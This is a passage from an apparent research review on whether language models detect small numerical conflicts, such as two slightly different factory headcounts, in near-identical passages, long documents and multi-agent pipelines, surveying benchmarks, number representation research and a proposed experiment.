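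The smallest numerical change Wu and colleagues made was 20%, about seven times the 2.8% gap between the two headcounts. If the trend continued below 20%, models would adopt a 2.8% error even more readily, but that is untested. Their measure records only which value a model used, so a model that noticed the conflict and chose the document's value without comment would look the same as one that noticed nothing.

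In one part of the study, the researchers did add four documents on similar topics to the altered one. When GPT-4o's own answer had been correct, it adopted the false value 38% of the time, down from 58%. For Claude Opus, the rate fell from 29% to 24%. The extra documents were chosen because they resembled the question, not because they gave a different number, so this part doesn't test conflict between passages either.

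### Two copies with a few lines missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing near-identical passages, but it removes lines instead of changing numbers. It gave models an original text and a copy missing about 10% of its lines, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, lists of numbers and proposed changes to software.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71%. It scored 87% on poems and 95% on lists of numbers, but only 31% on software changes. GPT-4.1 scored 54%, 58% and 36% on the same three tasks. Some of the lists go up or down in equal steps, so the copy alone can show that a number is missing.

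Fu and colleagues also tried adding lines to the copy instead of removing them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored nearly 99.5% on poems with added lines, compared with 74%, 30% and 33% on poems with missing lines.

This doesn't necessarily show that models compare two copies well, because the added lines came from a dataset of Harry Potter text. A line about Hogwarts stands out in a nineteenth-century poem even if the model never compares the copies. A sentence like "It had 1,248 employees" is harder to notice because it looks ordinary in a description of a factory.

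The result most relevant to similarity is that models did worse when fewer lines were missing, mainly on poems and lists of numbers. A copy with fewer missing lines is more like the original, so similarity could be making the differences harder to notice. Fu and colleagues suggest another explanation. When many lines are missing, several are often in a row, and a model can recite them as one block, but isolated omissions force it to start and stop.

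The scoring may also explain part of the effect. Suppose a model always finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly lists five others. If 50 lines are missing, its F1 is 84%. If five are missing, the model is just as good at finding them, but its F1 is 57% because the five false alarms outnumber the four lines it found.

A changed number should be easier to find than a missing line because it leaves something to compare. When Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check clinical notes, draws a similar distinction, since a checker can quote a false statement but not an omission. Its verification panel upheld 32% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6% of the suspected omissions. *AbsenceBench* is therefore good evidence that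 models can fail to compare two copies reliably, but its scores probably overstate how often they would miss a changed headcount.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

### Matching text could also help

There are good reasons to expect small numerical differences to be easier to notice in near-identical passages. To find a contradiction, a model has to work out which statements in the two texts are about the same thing. Hossain and Karmaker's results suggest that this search accounts for most of the difficulty in long texts. In near-identical passages the search is easy, because each sentence has an almost exact copy in the other passage. Once the model has matched the two sentences about employees, only the numbers differ.

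If this is right, shared wording should help most when the model has a lot of text to search. It might help the model connect two paragraphs about Tarnholt among 20 others, but two short paragraphs next to each other need little searching whether or not their wording matches.

A test of mathematical reasoning offers some indirect support. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took correct step-by-step solutions and had a language model replace one step with a version that didn't follow from the steps before. Other models then judged whether the new step followed. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 93% of the 130 replacements that changed only a number and stayed very close to the original wording, and 81% of the 37 that reworded the step moderately. It also wrongly flagged 10% of the original steps.

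So small edits weren't harder to catch here, and may have been easier. But o4-mini never saw the original step, so it couldn't compare the two versions and had to check the new step against the earlier part of the solution. The groups probably differed in other ways too, because o4-mini did better on steps with a lot of mathematical notation, and a step in which only a number changed must contain a number. The group of 37 is also small, and three or four more catches in it would have closed most of the gap.

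*Diff-XYZ* (2025) tests how well models handle diffs, which list the lines that differ between two versions of a program, and reports that leading models perform strongly. But software normally produces the diff by comparing the two versions, so a model reading it doesn't have to find the change itself. A model could therefore handle diffs very well and still miss a digit that differs between two paragraphs of prose.

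### Why the case is so rarely tested

Researchers who plant numerical errors tend to plant large ones. The smallest numerical change in *ClashEval* was 20%, and the smallest fixed change in *NumPert* was 10%. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a study of how errors spread between AI agents, shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% but did not change years. Large changes are convenient because they can't be explained as rounding.

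Naturally occurring errors are often smaller. Of the inconsistencies that Semnani and colleagues confirmed in Wikipedia, 23% were off by a single unit, often a year. If one article gave a birth year of 1859 and another gave 1860, the difference would be 0.05%, far smaller than any in the experiments above. Percentages are a poor measure for years, but a mistyped final digit in a four-digit headcount also changes it by less than 1%.

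Near-identical wording is also rare in these datasets. Hossain and Karmaker, for example, filtered it out of most of their benchmark, which makes sense for a study of how different sources cover an event.

The dataset behind *NumPert* labels claims as true, false or conflicting, but Aarnes and Setty dropped the conflicting claims because of their "inherent ambiguity". That exclusion covers more than disagreements about numbers, but it means that no answer in the experiment corresponds to conflicting evidence.

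Many studies use a language model to grade answers, and the grader needs a rule for whether two slightly different numbers match. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, study how to remove facts from a trained model. One of their facts is that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and a language model judges whether an answer reveals it. A tolerant judge is sensible there, since a model that answers "about 72 seconds" has clearly not forgotten the fact. In a test of whether models notice conflicting numbers, the same tolerance would be a serious mistake, because the grader would count 1,248 as a match for 1,284 and mark a real detection as a false alarm.

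Software that combines facts must also decide whether similar values match or conflict. *NuggetIndex* (2026) describes a retrieval index that stores facts separately from their source documents. When two documents give values for the same fact, the index breaks each value into short sequences of characters and divides the number of sequences the values share by the number that appear in either. It merges the values if the result is at least 0.85. Otherwise, it can treat them as a conflict.

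When split into three-character sequences, "1,284" and "1,248" share one sequence out of five, a score of 0.2, so the index would store them separately. But if the numbers appear in longer, otherwise identical phrases, the score rises with phrase length. At roughly 55 characters it passes 0.85, and the index would store the two headcounts as one fact. In a system like this, text matching can hide a changed number before the text reaches a language model. Storing the number separately from its surrounding words would avoid the problem.

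### An experiment that would settle it

The factory paragraphs are easy to turn into a proper test. Researchers could invent 200 factories, so that no model has any memory of them, and write pairs of paragraphs that differ in four ways:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Shared wording | identical except for the number; same facts in different words; separate descriptions that share only the headcount |
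| Second headcount (the first is 1,284) | 1,283; 1,248; 1,412; 2,568 |
| Distance | next to each other; 20 unrelated passages in between |
| Instruction | list every fact on which the passages differ; say whether they contradict each other; say how many people worked at the factory |

The second headcounts differ from the first by 0.08%, 2.8%, 10% and 100%. Combining all the settings gives 72 versions of each factory, or 14,400 contexts in total. For any one combination, a recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Averaging over combinations would make the main comparisons more precise.

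Both paragraphs should give the date of the count and who it includes, for example "on 31 December 2024, including part-time and agency staff". Otherwise the wording would affect the correct answer as well as the difficulty. Paragraphs with identical wording probably report the same count, but separately written ones might not, so a model could reasonably decide that they don't conflict.

The experiment also needs pairs that don't contradict each other. In one set, both paragraphs would have the same number, 1,284. In another, the numbers would differ just as they do in the contradictory pairs, but one would be the count for 2023 and the other for 2024. A model that flags any difference between two numbers would catch every contradictory pair but also wrongly flag every pair in this second set. Subtracting a model's false-alarm rate on the compatible pairs from its recall on the contradictory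 pairs at each gap size would show how well it tells them apart.

Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Models fail to register small gaps | They leave small gaps out even when listing every difference |
| Models register small gaps but dismiss them | They list both headcounts, but say that the passages don't contradict each other |
| Matching text hides the change | With the same two numbers, recall is lowest when the other words are identical |
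| Matching text exposes the change | With the same two numbers, recall is highest when the other words are identical, especially when the passages are far apart |

A few extra pairs would separate the effect of the size of the gap from the effect of how different the numbers look. Changing 1,284 to 7,284 alters one digit but raises the headcount by 467%, while changing 1,999 to 2,000 alters every digit but raises it by 0.05%. If models miss the first change more often than the second, how different the numbers look matters more than the size of the gap.

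The order of the paragraphs should vary at random, but the instruction should always be in the same place because its position can affect scores. In *AbsenceBench*, moving the instruction from before the two texts to after them cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems from 79% to 66%.

Testing all the combinations matters because the effect of shared wording may depend on the instruction. Identical wording may help a model told to compare two paragraphs. But a model that only has to report the headcount may treat the second paragraph as a repeat of the first and answer "1,284". Averaging over both instructions could cancel out these effects, so that shared wording would appear to make no difference.

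## Why might a changed number in familiar text be easy to miss?

Only an experiment like this one can show whether models miss conflicts like Tarnholt's unusually often, but there are at least four reasons they might. A model could store the two headcounts too imprecisely to tell them apart. It could treat the matching words around them as a sign that the paragraphs agree. It could copy one headcount into its answer without comparing it with the other. Or it could detect the difference but treat it as unimportant. Research on other tasks supports parts of each explanation, but applying any of them to the factory paragraphs is conjecture, and more than one could be true.

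### The model may not store the numbers exactly

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or groups of digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways of splitting numbers. Qwen models use a separate token for each digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

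Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), so 1284 becomes 128 and 4. A comma can change the split. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, explain that the tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 always gives a comma its own token, which leaves 284 in one piece. Under these rules, the two headcounts become:

| Method | First headcount | Second headcount |
|---|---|---|
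| One digit per token, no comma | 1 / 2 / 8 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 4 / 8 |
| Groups of three from the left, no comma | 128 / 4 | 124 / 8 |
| Groups of three, with comma | 1 / , / 284 | 1 / , / 248 |

At least one token differs in every row, so the model always receives the difference. Tokenisation could cause more trouble when two passages format the same number differently. The model would then have to recognise that 1284, split into 128 and 4, is the same headcount as 1,284, split into 1, a comma and 284.

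The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it in a series of layers. Researchers can test what a vector contains by training a probe, a simple program that tries to recover the number written in the text. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) did this with several small open models in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. Their probe's estimates were off by about 2.3% in simple artificial text and 19% in scientific papers. The two headcounts differ by 2.8%, so a model that relied on estimates this rough could easily confuse them.

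Models also seem to compress large numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that the distances between number vectors in three small models followed a roughly logarithmic scale, and *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports similar compression. On such a scale, the distance between two numbers depends on their ratio. The distance between 1,284 and 1,248 is ln(1,284 / 1,248), or about 0.028. The distance between 1,284 and 2,568 is ln 2, or about 0.693, roughly 24 times as large.

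But a vector that gives a rough idea of a number's size can also contain its exact digits. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* that models represent numbers as combinations of waves with different frequencies. This works a little like a clock, where the slow hand gives the approximate time and the fast one makes it precise. A probe designed for this pattern identified exact values from 0 to 999 in ordinary text, with more than 90% accuracy in most cases tested. For longer numbers, the last token's vector also contained the preceding piece of the number, which the probe recovered 99% of the time in a small Llama model. The less accurate probes therefore probably underestimate what models store.

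Cacioli's behavioural tests also suggest that models keep exact digits. Llama 3 8B had to choose the larger of two quantities written in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". It was right 75% of the time when the quantities were 5% apart and 89% when one was three times the other. With plain digits, it was right 99.9% of the time. Mistral 7B scored 50% on plain digits because it chose according to the order of the options, but it scored above 97% with a different prompt. None of these tests used a gap as small as 2.8%.

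Shared digits may cause more confusion than imprecise storage does. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. The ratings depended both on how close the numbers were in size and on how many characters had to change to turn one number into the other. Together, these explained 73% of the variation.

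Marjieh and colleagues then tested whether this affected a practical choice. In one example, the model had to pick which of two test tubes, 685 or 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube, which shared more digits with the target, in 37% of three-digit cases and 47% of five-digit cases. GPT-4o chose it in 0.02% and 0.41%. The two headcounts are close in size and differ in only two digits, so they should seem similar by either measure. Still, GPT-4o's results suggest that stronger models rarely have this problem.

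Asking a model that missed the conflict to write out both headcounts can test whether imprecise storage caused the miss. If the model writes 1,284 and 1,248, it had access to both exact numbers, so imprecise storage can't explain the miss.

### Matching words may pass for agreement

Some older NLI classifiers treated shared words as a sign of agreement. A classifier can score well this way if most sentence pairs in its training data that share many words also agree, but it fails when two sentences use the same words to mean different things.

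In 2019, McCoy and colleagues published HANS, a test set of such pairs. For example, "If the artist slept, the doctor ran" does not entail "The artist slept", even though the first sentence contains every word of the second. According to the summary in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023), the classifiers were almost always right when the first sentence entailed the second, but in most of the other cases their accuracy was close to 0%, because they still answered "entailment".

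Later results are mixed. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a test in which GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa scored about the same on HANS after training on the same NLI data, so greater size alone may not remove the shortcut. But *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists best-case scores of 98% and 99% on the word-overlap part of HANS, so classifiers can learn to avoid the shortcut.

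These models were all trained specifically for NLI, and the sentences differed in structure rather than in a number. Aarnes and Setty's Qwen3-8B model is closer to the factory case because it accepted most wrong numbers after training on ordinary claims. A recent model can apparently learn something like this shortcut, but this result doesn't show that models have it without such training.

The effect of shared wording is clearer in search systems. Many of them use an embedding model, which converts a passage into a single vector called an embedding. The system then compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A single vector has to summarise everything in the passage, and the model is trained mostly to capture the overall meaning. When one digit changes, nearly everything else that determines the vector stays the same.

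*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar sentences look to an embedding model when only a number differs. The researchers made 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholder named John Smith, inserting each number from 1 to 1,000 as the size of his shareholding, and converted each version to a vector with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Sentences with consecutive numbers had cosine similarities close to 1. The similarities were lower when the researchers used the numbers alone, so the surrounding words accounted for part of the similarity between the sentences.

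They also tested 13 embedding models on questions such as which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200. Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 220 and 180. The models had to place the correct answer closer to the question. With four-digit numbers, their average accuracy was 50.0%, the same as guessing.

This helps explain why a search for Tarnholt would return both paragraphs, and why a near-duplicate filter might delete one. It is weak evidence about the language model that reads the results, because that model receives the text itself and has a separate vector for each token.

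In the experiment with invented factories, equal or better recall with identical wording would count against this explanation.

### Copying a number is simpler than comparing two

A language model uses earlier parts of the text through attention. At each token, components called attention heads give every earlier token a score for relevance, and bring information forward from the tokens with the highest scores. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a kind of attention head that continues repeated text. If each headcount were a single token, it would work like this on the factory paragraphs:

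1. In the first paragraph, an earlier attention head records that "1,284" came after "had".
2. When the model reaches "had" again, the induction head looks for a token that previously followed "had", and finds "1,284".
3. The induction head copies that information forward, which makes "1,284" a more likely next token.

The same mechanism can help answer a question. If the model begins its reply with "In 2024, Tarnholt had", an induction head can supply one of the two headcounts. None of these steps checks whether the headcounts match.

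To notice the conflict, a model must find both headcounts, compare them and let the result affect its answer. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can test whether two strings of equal length are identical. For each character in the second string, the first layer fetches the character in the same position in the first string and checks whether the two differ. The second layer checks whether any pair differed.

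So transformers can detect a changed digit in principle. The proof doesn't show that they learn to do this in ordinary training, and most passages that share a fact don't line up character by character.

The evidence for copying is stronger. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. Switching off the strongest one made the models worse at copying, but switching off the part of the same layer that processes each token separately did at least as much damage. Two kinds of attention head are enough for copying in a very small model, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger ones. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), some induction heads also match words with related meanings, and another mechanism prevents naive copying in many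 contexts.

The idea that copying makes models miss contradictions is conjecture, and copying could even help models notice them. When a model reaches the headcount in the second paragraph, its induction heads should favour "1,284", but the text has "1,248". If later processing uses this failed prediction, the model could detect the change.

A model may answer a comparison wrongly even when it has the information to get it right. Yuchi and colleagues asked small models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A simple classifier could read the correct order from a model's internal state more than 90% of the time, but the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. Models' low scores at finding missing lines in *AbsenceBench* also fit the idea that comparing is difficult.

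If models miss the conflict because they copy without comparing, telling them to compare the two headcounts should help a lot. If they still miss it just as often, they must be missing it for another reason.

### The model may consider the difference unimportant

A model could also compare the headcounts correctly and still not mention the difference. It might treat one figure as newer or as a typing error, and the difference as something the user doesn't need to know. Swapping digits is a common typing error, so it would be a natural explanation for the difference between 1,284 and 1,248.

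It would sometimes be reasonable for a model not to mention the contradiction. If a user asks whether the factory has more than 1,000 employees, both paragraphs lead to the same answer. But the model should report both numbers to someone who needs the exact headcount for a legal form.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models make judgements like this. In *NumPert*, for example, a model dismissed a $30,000 difference as minor. Context also affects how similar a model rates two numbers. When Marjieh and colleagues labelled the numbers as text instead of integers, shared digits explained more of the variation in the similarity ratings and numerical size explained less. But they asked only for ratings, and a model can rate two numbers as very similar and still treat the difference as worth mentioning.

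A researcher could test this explanation by making the difference matter to the user. Both paragraphs would give the same date and counting method, and the user would say that even a difference of one employee is important. If models left the difference unmentioned as often as before, it would be hard to argue that they had judged it unimportant. Internal signals of conflict might also help distinguish a difference the model dismissed from one it never noticed.

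### Which remedies should work under each explanation

The explanations lead to different predictions about whether it would help to reason step by step, quote both headcounts before answering, or use a tool that compares the two texts character by character.

| If the cause is | Step-by-step reasoning | Quoting both values first | Text-comparison tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise storage | Little help | Little help, and some quotes will be wrong | Large help, because the tool finds the difference itself |
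| Matching words | Helps if the model checks each fact separately | Helps, because it removes the matching words | Large help |
| Copying without comparing | Helps if the reasoning includes a comparison | Large help | Large help |
| A judgement that the gap is unimportant | Could help, or produce more excuses for the gap | Helps only if the request suggests that exact figures matter | Little help, because the model can still dismiss the difference |

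Experiments on arithmetic offer some support for quoting. Singh and Strouse asked a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to add seven- to nine-digit numbers. It got 76% of the sums right when the numbers had no commas and 98% when they did. It did nearly as well when it was given numbers without commas but first rewrote them with commas. Restating numbers can therefore fix problems caused by how a tokeniser splits them, but addition is a different task from checking whether two headcounts match.

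The evidence on reasoning is less consistent. In tests by Gokul and colleagues, telling models to think step by step increased one model's recall and reduced another's. This could happen if some models use the extra steps to compare facts and others use them to explain differences away, but the results don't show whether they did.

Mistakes in the quotes could also help identify the cause. If a model quotes the headcounts as 1,284 and 1,264, it may have stored the second imprecisely. If it writes 1,284 twice, a copying error is more likely. The same words come before both numbers, so an induction head that matches those words could easily copy from the wrong paragraph. A model that quotes both correctly but still answers "1,284" without comment may have treated the difference as unimportant.

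However, asking for both headcounts also suggests that the user cares about the difference. If the model then reports the conflict, the request may have made the difference seem important rather than helped the model compare the two numbers. Asking for every number in both paragraphs would reduce this problem because it wouldn't single out the headcounts.

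## What happens when the conflicting facts lie far apart or are read by different agents?

So far, Tarnholt's two headcounts have been in short paragraphs that a model receives together. In practice, one might be in an annual report and the other on page 140 of a pension agreement in a different folder. The model then has to find and read both figures, and in a large collection it may never open one of the documents. It also needs to have both figures available when it compares them. If it keeps only a summary of the annual report, and the summary leaves out the headcount, it can't notice that the pension agreement gives a different number.

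A low detection rate doesn't show which obstacle caused it, but two recent studies help tell the obstacles apart. One puts a whole document into the model's context, which mostly removes the first obstacle. The other tracks which agents read each figure and whom they tell about it.

### One inconsistency in a long document

*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) introduced FIND, a set of 500 documents, each with an inconsistency inserted by hand by financial experts. Each one took an average of two hours to create, annotate and review. The median document has 35,000 tokens, and a quarter have more than 78,000. The researchers set aside 125 documents for development and tested models on the other 375, which came in equal numbers from US labour statistics reports, credit analyses of bonds, quarterly company filings, bond disclosures by US municipalities,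 and old non-fiction books.

The inconsistencies are of three types:

- **Numerical (204 in the test set).** A text gives a municipality's "free cash" for 2023 as $32,813,163, but the table with it has $38,813,163. Only one digit differs.
- **Textual (63).** A company filing counts revenue expected more than a year later as a short-term liability. Some of these take specialist knowledge to recognise.
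- **Structural (108).** A paragraph about part-time workers refers readers to Table 3, which turns out to be about occupations.

Models had to list every inconsistency they could find, quote the relevant text and explain the problem. Lovering and colleagues asked for a full list because a model limited to one answer might report a genuine mistake by the original author and get no credit for it. GPT-4.1 then judged whether anything on the list matched the inserted inconsistency. It agreed almost perfectly with people on a sample of 200 responses. The score is therefore recall, in percent:

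| Model | All | Numerical | Textual | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64 | 68 | 70 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 | 67 | 65 | 48 |
| o3 | 53 | 58 | 59 | 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 | 60 | 56 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 | 50 | 46 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 45 | 49 | 23 |
| o3-mini | 19 | 24 | 27 | 6 |

Four open models all scored below 25%. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

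Models found numerical inconsistencies about as easily as textual ones. Structural inconsistencies were harder for every model in the table, perhaps because many involve missing content, such as an omitted table.

A separate score measured how closely the model's quotes matched the text the experts had marked. GPT-5 got only 33 out of 100, but small differences in where a quote begins and ends can lower this score, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 located the inconsistencies badly.

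### Length is not the same as distance

Models generally did worse on longer documents. GPT-5 found 87% of the inconsistencies in the labour statistics reports, which average 10,000 tokens, and 43% in the municipal disclosures, which average 123,000. But length doesn't fully explain the differences, because GPT-5 found 73% in the company filings and 67% in the much shorter credit analyses. After allowing for the source and the type of inconsistency, Lovering and colleagues found that recall fell by about 2.6 points for every extra 10,000 tokens, for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

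All seven models in the table missed the same 78 inconsistencies. The documents containing them had a median length of about 76,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the others.

Missing text doesn't explain these failures. The researchers cut documents off at 105,000 tokens, which shortened up to 83 of them but removed relevant text from only two, and only for two open models. GPT-5 therefore had all the relevant text in its context and still missed 36% of the inconsistencies.

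Conflicting facts in a long document may be close together. In one municipal disclosure, a column of school enrolments adds up to 5,208, but the total at the bottom is 5,155. Such an error is harder to find in a longer document because there is more to check, even though the numbers are no farther apart.

The evidence on distance is mixed. In the context-validator study, the distance between conflicting documents made little difference to most models. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) found a larger effect when models had to complete a program using several pieces of code from a long context. Their performance fluctuated by 20% to 30% as the researchers moved the pieces from side by side to evenly spread out. Those models are now old, and completing a program doesn't require a model to notice that two pieces disagree.

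Models can have difficulty comparing items in a long context even when the items are next to each other. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models lists of random "words", each about 128,000 tokens long. The models found it harder to pick out a run of words in alphabetical order than a run in which every word contained certain strings of letters. Finding alphabetical order requires comparing neighbouring words, while a model can check for letters one word at a time, so the extra difficulty came from the comparison. Jain and Velingker suggest that models represent individual words more consistently than relations between words.

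They also changed the question from finding one matching run to finding all of them. Only one existed, so the right answer stayed the same, but most models became much less accurate, while Claude Opus improved. A model asked to find every inconsistency in a document also has to rule out everything else.

### Mistakes that the original authors made

GPT-5 also reported problems that the experts hadn't inserted. Lovering and colleagues had financial experts grade these extra reports for 125 FIND documents. The experts judged 52.5% to be genuine inconsistencies, and 66.6% to be either genuine or otherwise useful. These judgements were difficult, and two graders agreed on only 59% of the items before discussing their differences.

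Precision was higher on 50 research papers about language processing, where two of the researchers accepted 136 of GPT-5's 196 suggestions (69%). Most of the mistakes were small, and none changed a paper's conclusions.

Errors that people already knew about were harder to find. Later versions of 25 of the papers had corrected an inconsistency, and GPT-5 found 12 of these inconsistencies in the earlier versions. It did far worse on 45 financial reports in which analysts had discovered errors, mostly wrong sums in long tables. GPT-5 found 7% of these errors, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, found 11%. Each error involved 19 separate pieces of text on average, compared with five in FIND. A model that reads every number in a table can still miss a wrong sum if it doesn't use them all in the same calculation.

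The team also used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to check a draft of the FIND paper itself. The models found five previously unknown errors, including a test set listed as 375 documents in one place and 420 in another. But Kensho's web page about the study, *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025), describes an error that people found and the models missed. The columns of an appendix table were in the wrong order, so the table contradicted the results in the main text.

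The published paper seems to contain another error of this kind. Each table looks normal by itself, but the open models' overall scores don't match their scores by type of inconsistency. The scores would match if the rows for two of the models were swapped with the rows for the other two.

### Giving different documents to different agents

A system can divide long material among several agents. A lead agent assigns documents to workers, each with its own context, and writes the final answer from their reports. This helps with the first obstacle, because together the workers can read more documents. It can make the second obstacle worse, because one worker may read the annual report and another the pension agreement. *ContraVis* (2026), which describes a tool for reviewing contracts, warns of the same problem when software cuts a contract into pieces of fixed size. Related clauses can end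 up in separate contexts, where no model compares them.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*. They used 11 tasks from a legal benchmark in which agents review folders of documents before a business deal and write a report on any "red flags". They changed repeated numbers in some folders but not in others, creating 73 conflicts, with five to seven in each task.

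The agents received the benchmark's ordinary instructions. They knew they were looking for problems, but they were not warned that some numbers had been altered to conflict with others. The test therefore falls somewhere between asking agents to find contradictions and seeing whether they report them unprompted.

Zhang and colleagues compared three rules:

- **No delegation.** One agent reads the documents and writes the report.
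- **Optional delegation.** The lead can read documents itself, create workers, and give the same documents to more than one of them.
- **Compulsory delegation.** Workers read separate sets of documents. The lead can't open any of them and relies on what the workers report.

GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under each rule, with the same spending allowance. With 73 conflicts, three models and two attempts, each rule had 438 cases. A pair of values counted as read if both appeared in text that the agents' tools returned, including search excerpts. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the reports and counted a conflict as flagged only if the report pointed out the discrepancy and described the numbers accurately.

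| Model | Delegation | Agents read both values | Lead had both values | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 69.9% | 69.9% | 15.8% |
| | Optional | 67.1% | 63.0% | 23.3% |
| | Compulsory | 78.8% | 24.0% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 59.6% | 59.6% | 17.1% |
| | Optional | 65.1% | 63.7% | 19.2% |
| | Compulsory | 61.6% | 18.5% | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | None | 21.2% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
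| | Optional | 56.2% | 37.7% | 30.1% |
| | Compulsory | 65.8% | 30.8% | 17.8% |
| All three | None | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| | Optional | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| | Compulsory | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku flagged the same share of conflicts, although GPT-5.6 Luna read both conflicting values more than three times as often. Haiku rarely read both values, but its flag rate was about three quarters of the rate at which it read both. Reading both values more often would probably help Haiku, but GPT-5.6 Luna already did so for most conflicts and flagged few of them.

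Even an agent that read both values may not have had them in its context at the same time. The study counts everything an agent read during a task, but on a long task the agent can lose earlier details when the software shortens its context.

Every model flagged the conflict most often when delegation was optional, but the workers don't explain all of the improvement. Haiku, which improved most, created workers in all 22 of its attempts. The two GPT models created them in fewer than half of theirs, and each GPT model's workers reported both values in only one of 146 cases. The GPT models' gains of 7.5 and 2.1 points must have come mostly from something else, possibly chance.

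The fall from 16.2% to 13.2% under compulsory delegation is also small, a difference of 13 cases out of 438, and Haiku's rate rose slightly. The clearer result is that workers read both values much more often than a single agent did, but did not give more warnings.

### Where the conflict gets lost

Suppose that the folders are about the sale of the Tarnholt factory. The personnel folder has a headcount of 1,284, and the pension folder has 1,248. Under compulsory delegation, the conflict has to survive four stages:

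1. **Source read.** One worker reads the personnel folder and another reads the pension folder. In the study, workers had read both values in 301 of the 438 cases.
2. **Worker report.** Each worker summarises its folder for the lead. The second worker finds nothing odd about 1,248 employees and leaves the number out. Workers reported both values in only 107 cases.
3. **Lead's evidence.** The lead can't open the folders, so it also has both values in 107 cases. For Tarnholt it has only 1,284 and can't know that there is a conflict.
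4. **Final report.** Both values appeared in the final report in about 69 cases, and the report flagged the conflict in 58.

Most of the loss happens between the first two stages. A worker can summarise its own folder accurately and still leave out a crucial number, because that number only looks wrong next to one in another folder. Zhang and colleagues found that workers left out at least one of the two conflicting values in 73% of cases when different workers had read them, and in 50% when one worker had read both.

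To see whether splitting the values affected the result, the researchers compared each of these cases with the single agent's result for the same model, attempt and conflict.

| Who read the values under compulsory delegation | Cases | Flagged with compulsory delegation | Flagged by a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read them | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |

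Delegation helped when one worker had both values and hurt when the values were split between workers. The comparison slightly favors delegation because the table includes only cases where the workers had read both values, while the single agent may have missed one. That could explain part of delegation's advantage in the first row. In the second row, the single agent flagged nearly twice as many conflicts despite this disadvantage.

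Even when both values reached the lead, the final report often didn't flag the conflict. It flagged 52 of 72 conflicts when one worker supplied both values, but only 6 of 35 when the values came from different workers. A likely reason is that a worker who reports both headcounts has often noticed that they disagree and says so, and the lead only has to repeat the warning. When the headcounts arrive in separate reports, the lead has to compare them itself. The study doesn't test this explanation, and 35 cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

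*PARSER* (2026) describes individual cases of the same difficulty. Each worker in its system reads one piece of a long text and answers the lead's question, but the lead can't check the source behind an answer. In one case, the lead accepted a short, direct answer, "Prince Nicholas of Greece and Denmark", although another worker had supplied evidence against it. The paper describes this kind of failure as occasional. In another case, the question was about an aircraft called *L'Oiseau Blanc*, and the lead correctly ignored an answer about the painting *L'Oiseau bleu*. The lead could see the mix-up because the worker had mentioned the painting in its evidence.

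Letting agents talk to each other doesn't necessarily help. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gave four GPT-4.1 agents seven shared facts, plus one important fact each that the others didn't have. Agents with all the facts usually made the right decision. When the facts were divided, the group concentrated on the shared ones and failed to bring up the rest. These facts didn't contradict each other, but Tarnholt's second headcount would also be known to only one agent, with no particular reason to mention it.

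### What the delegation results leave open

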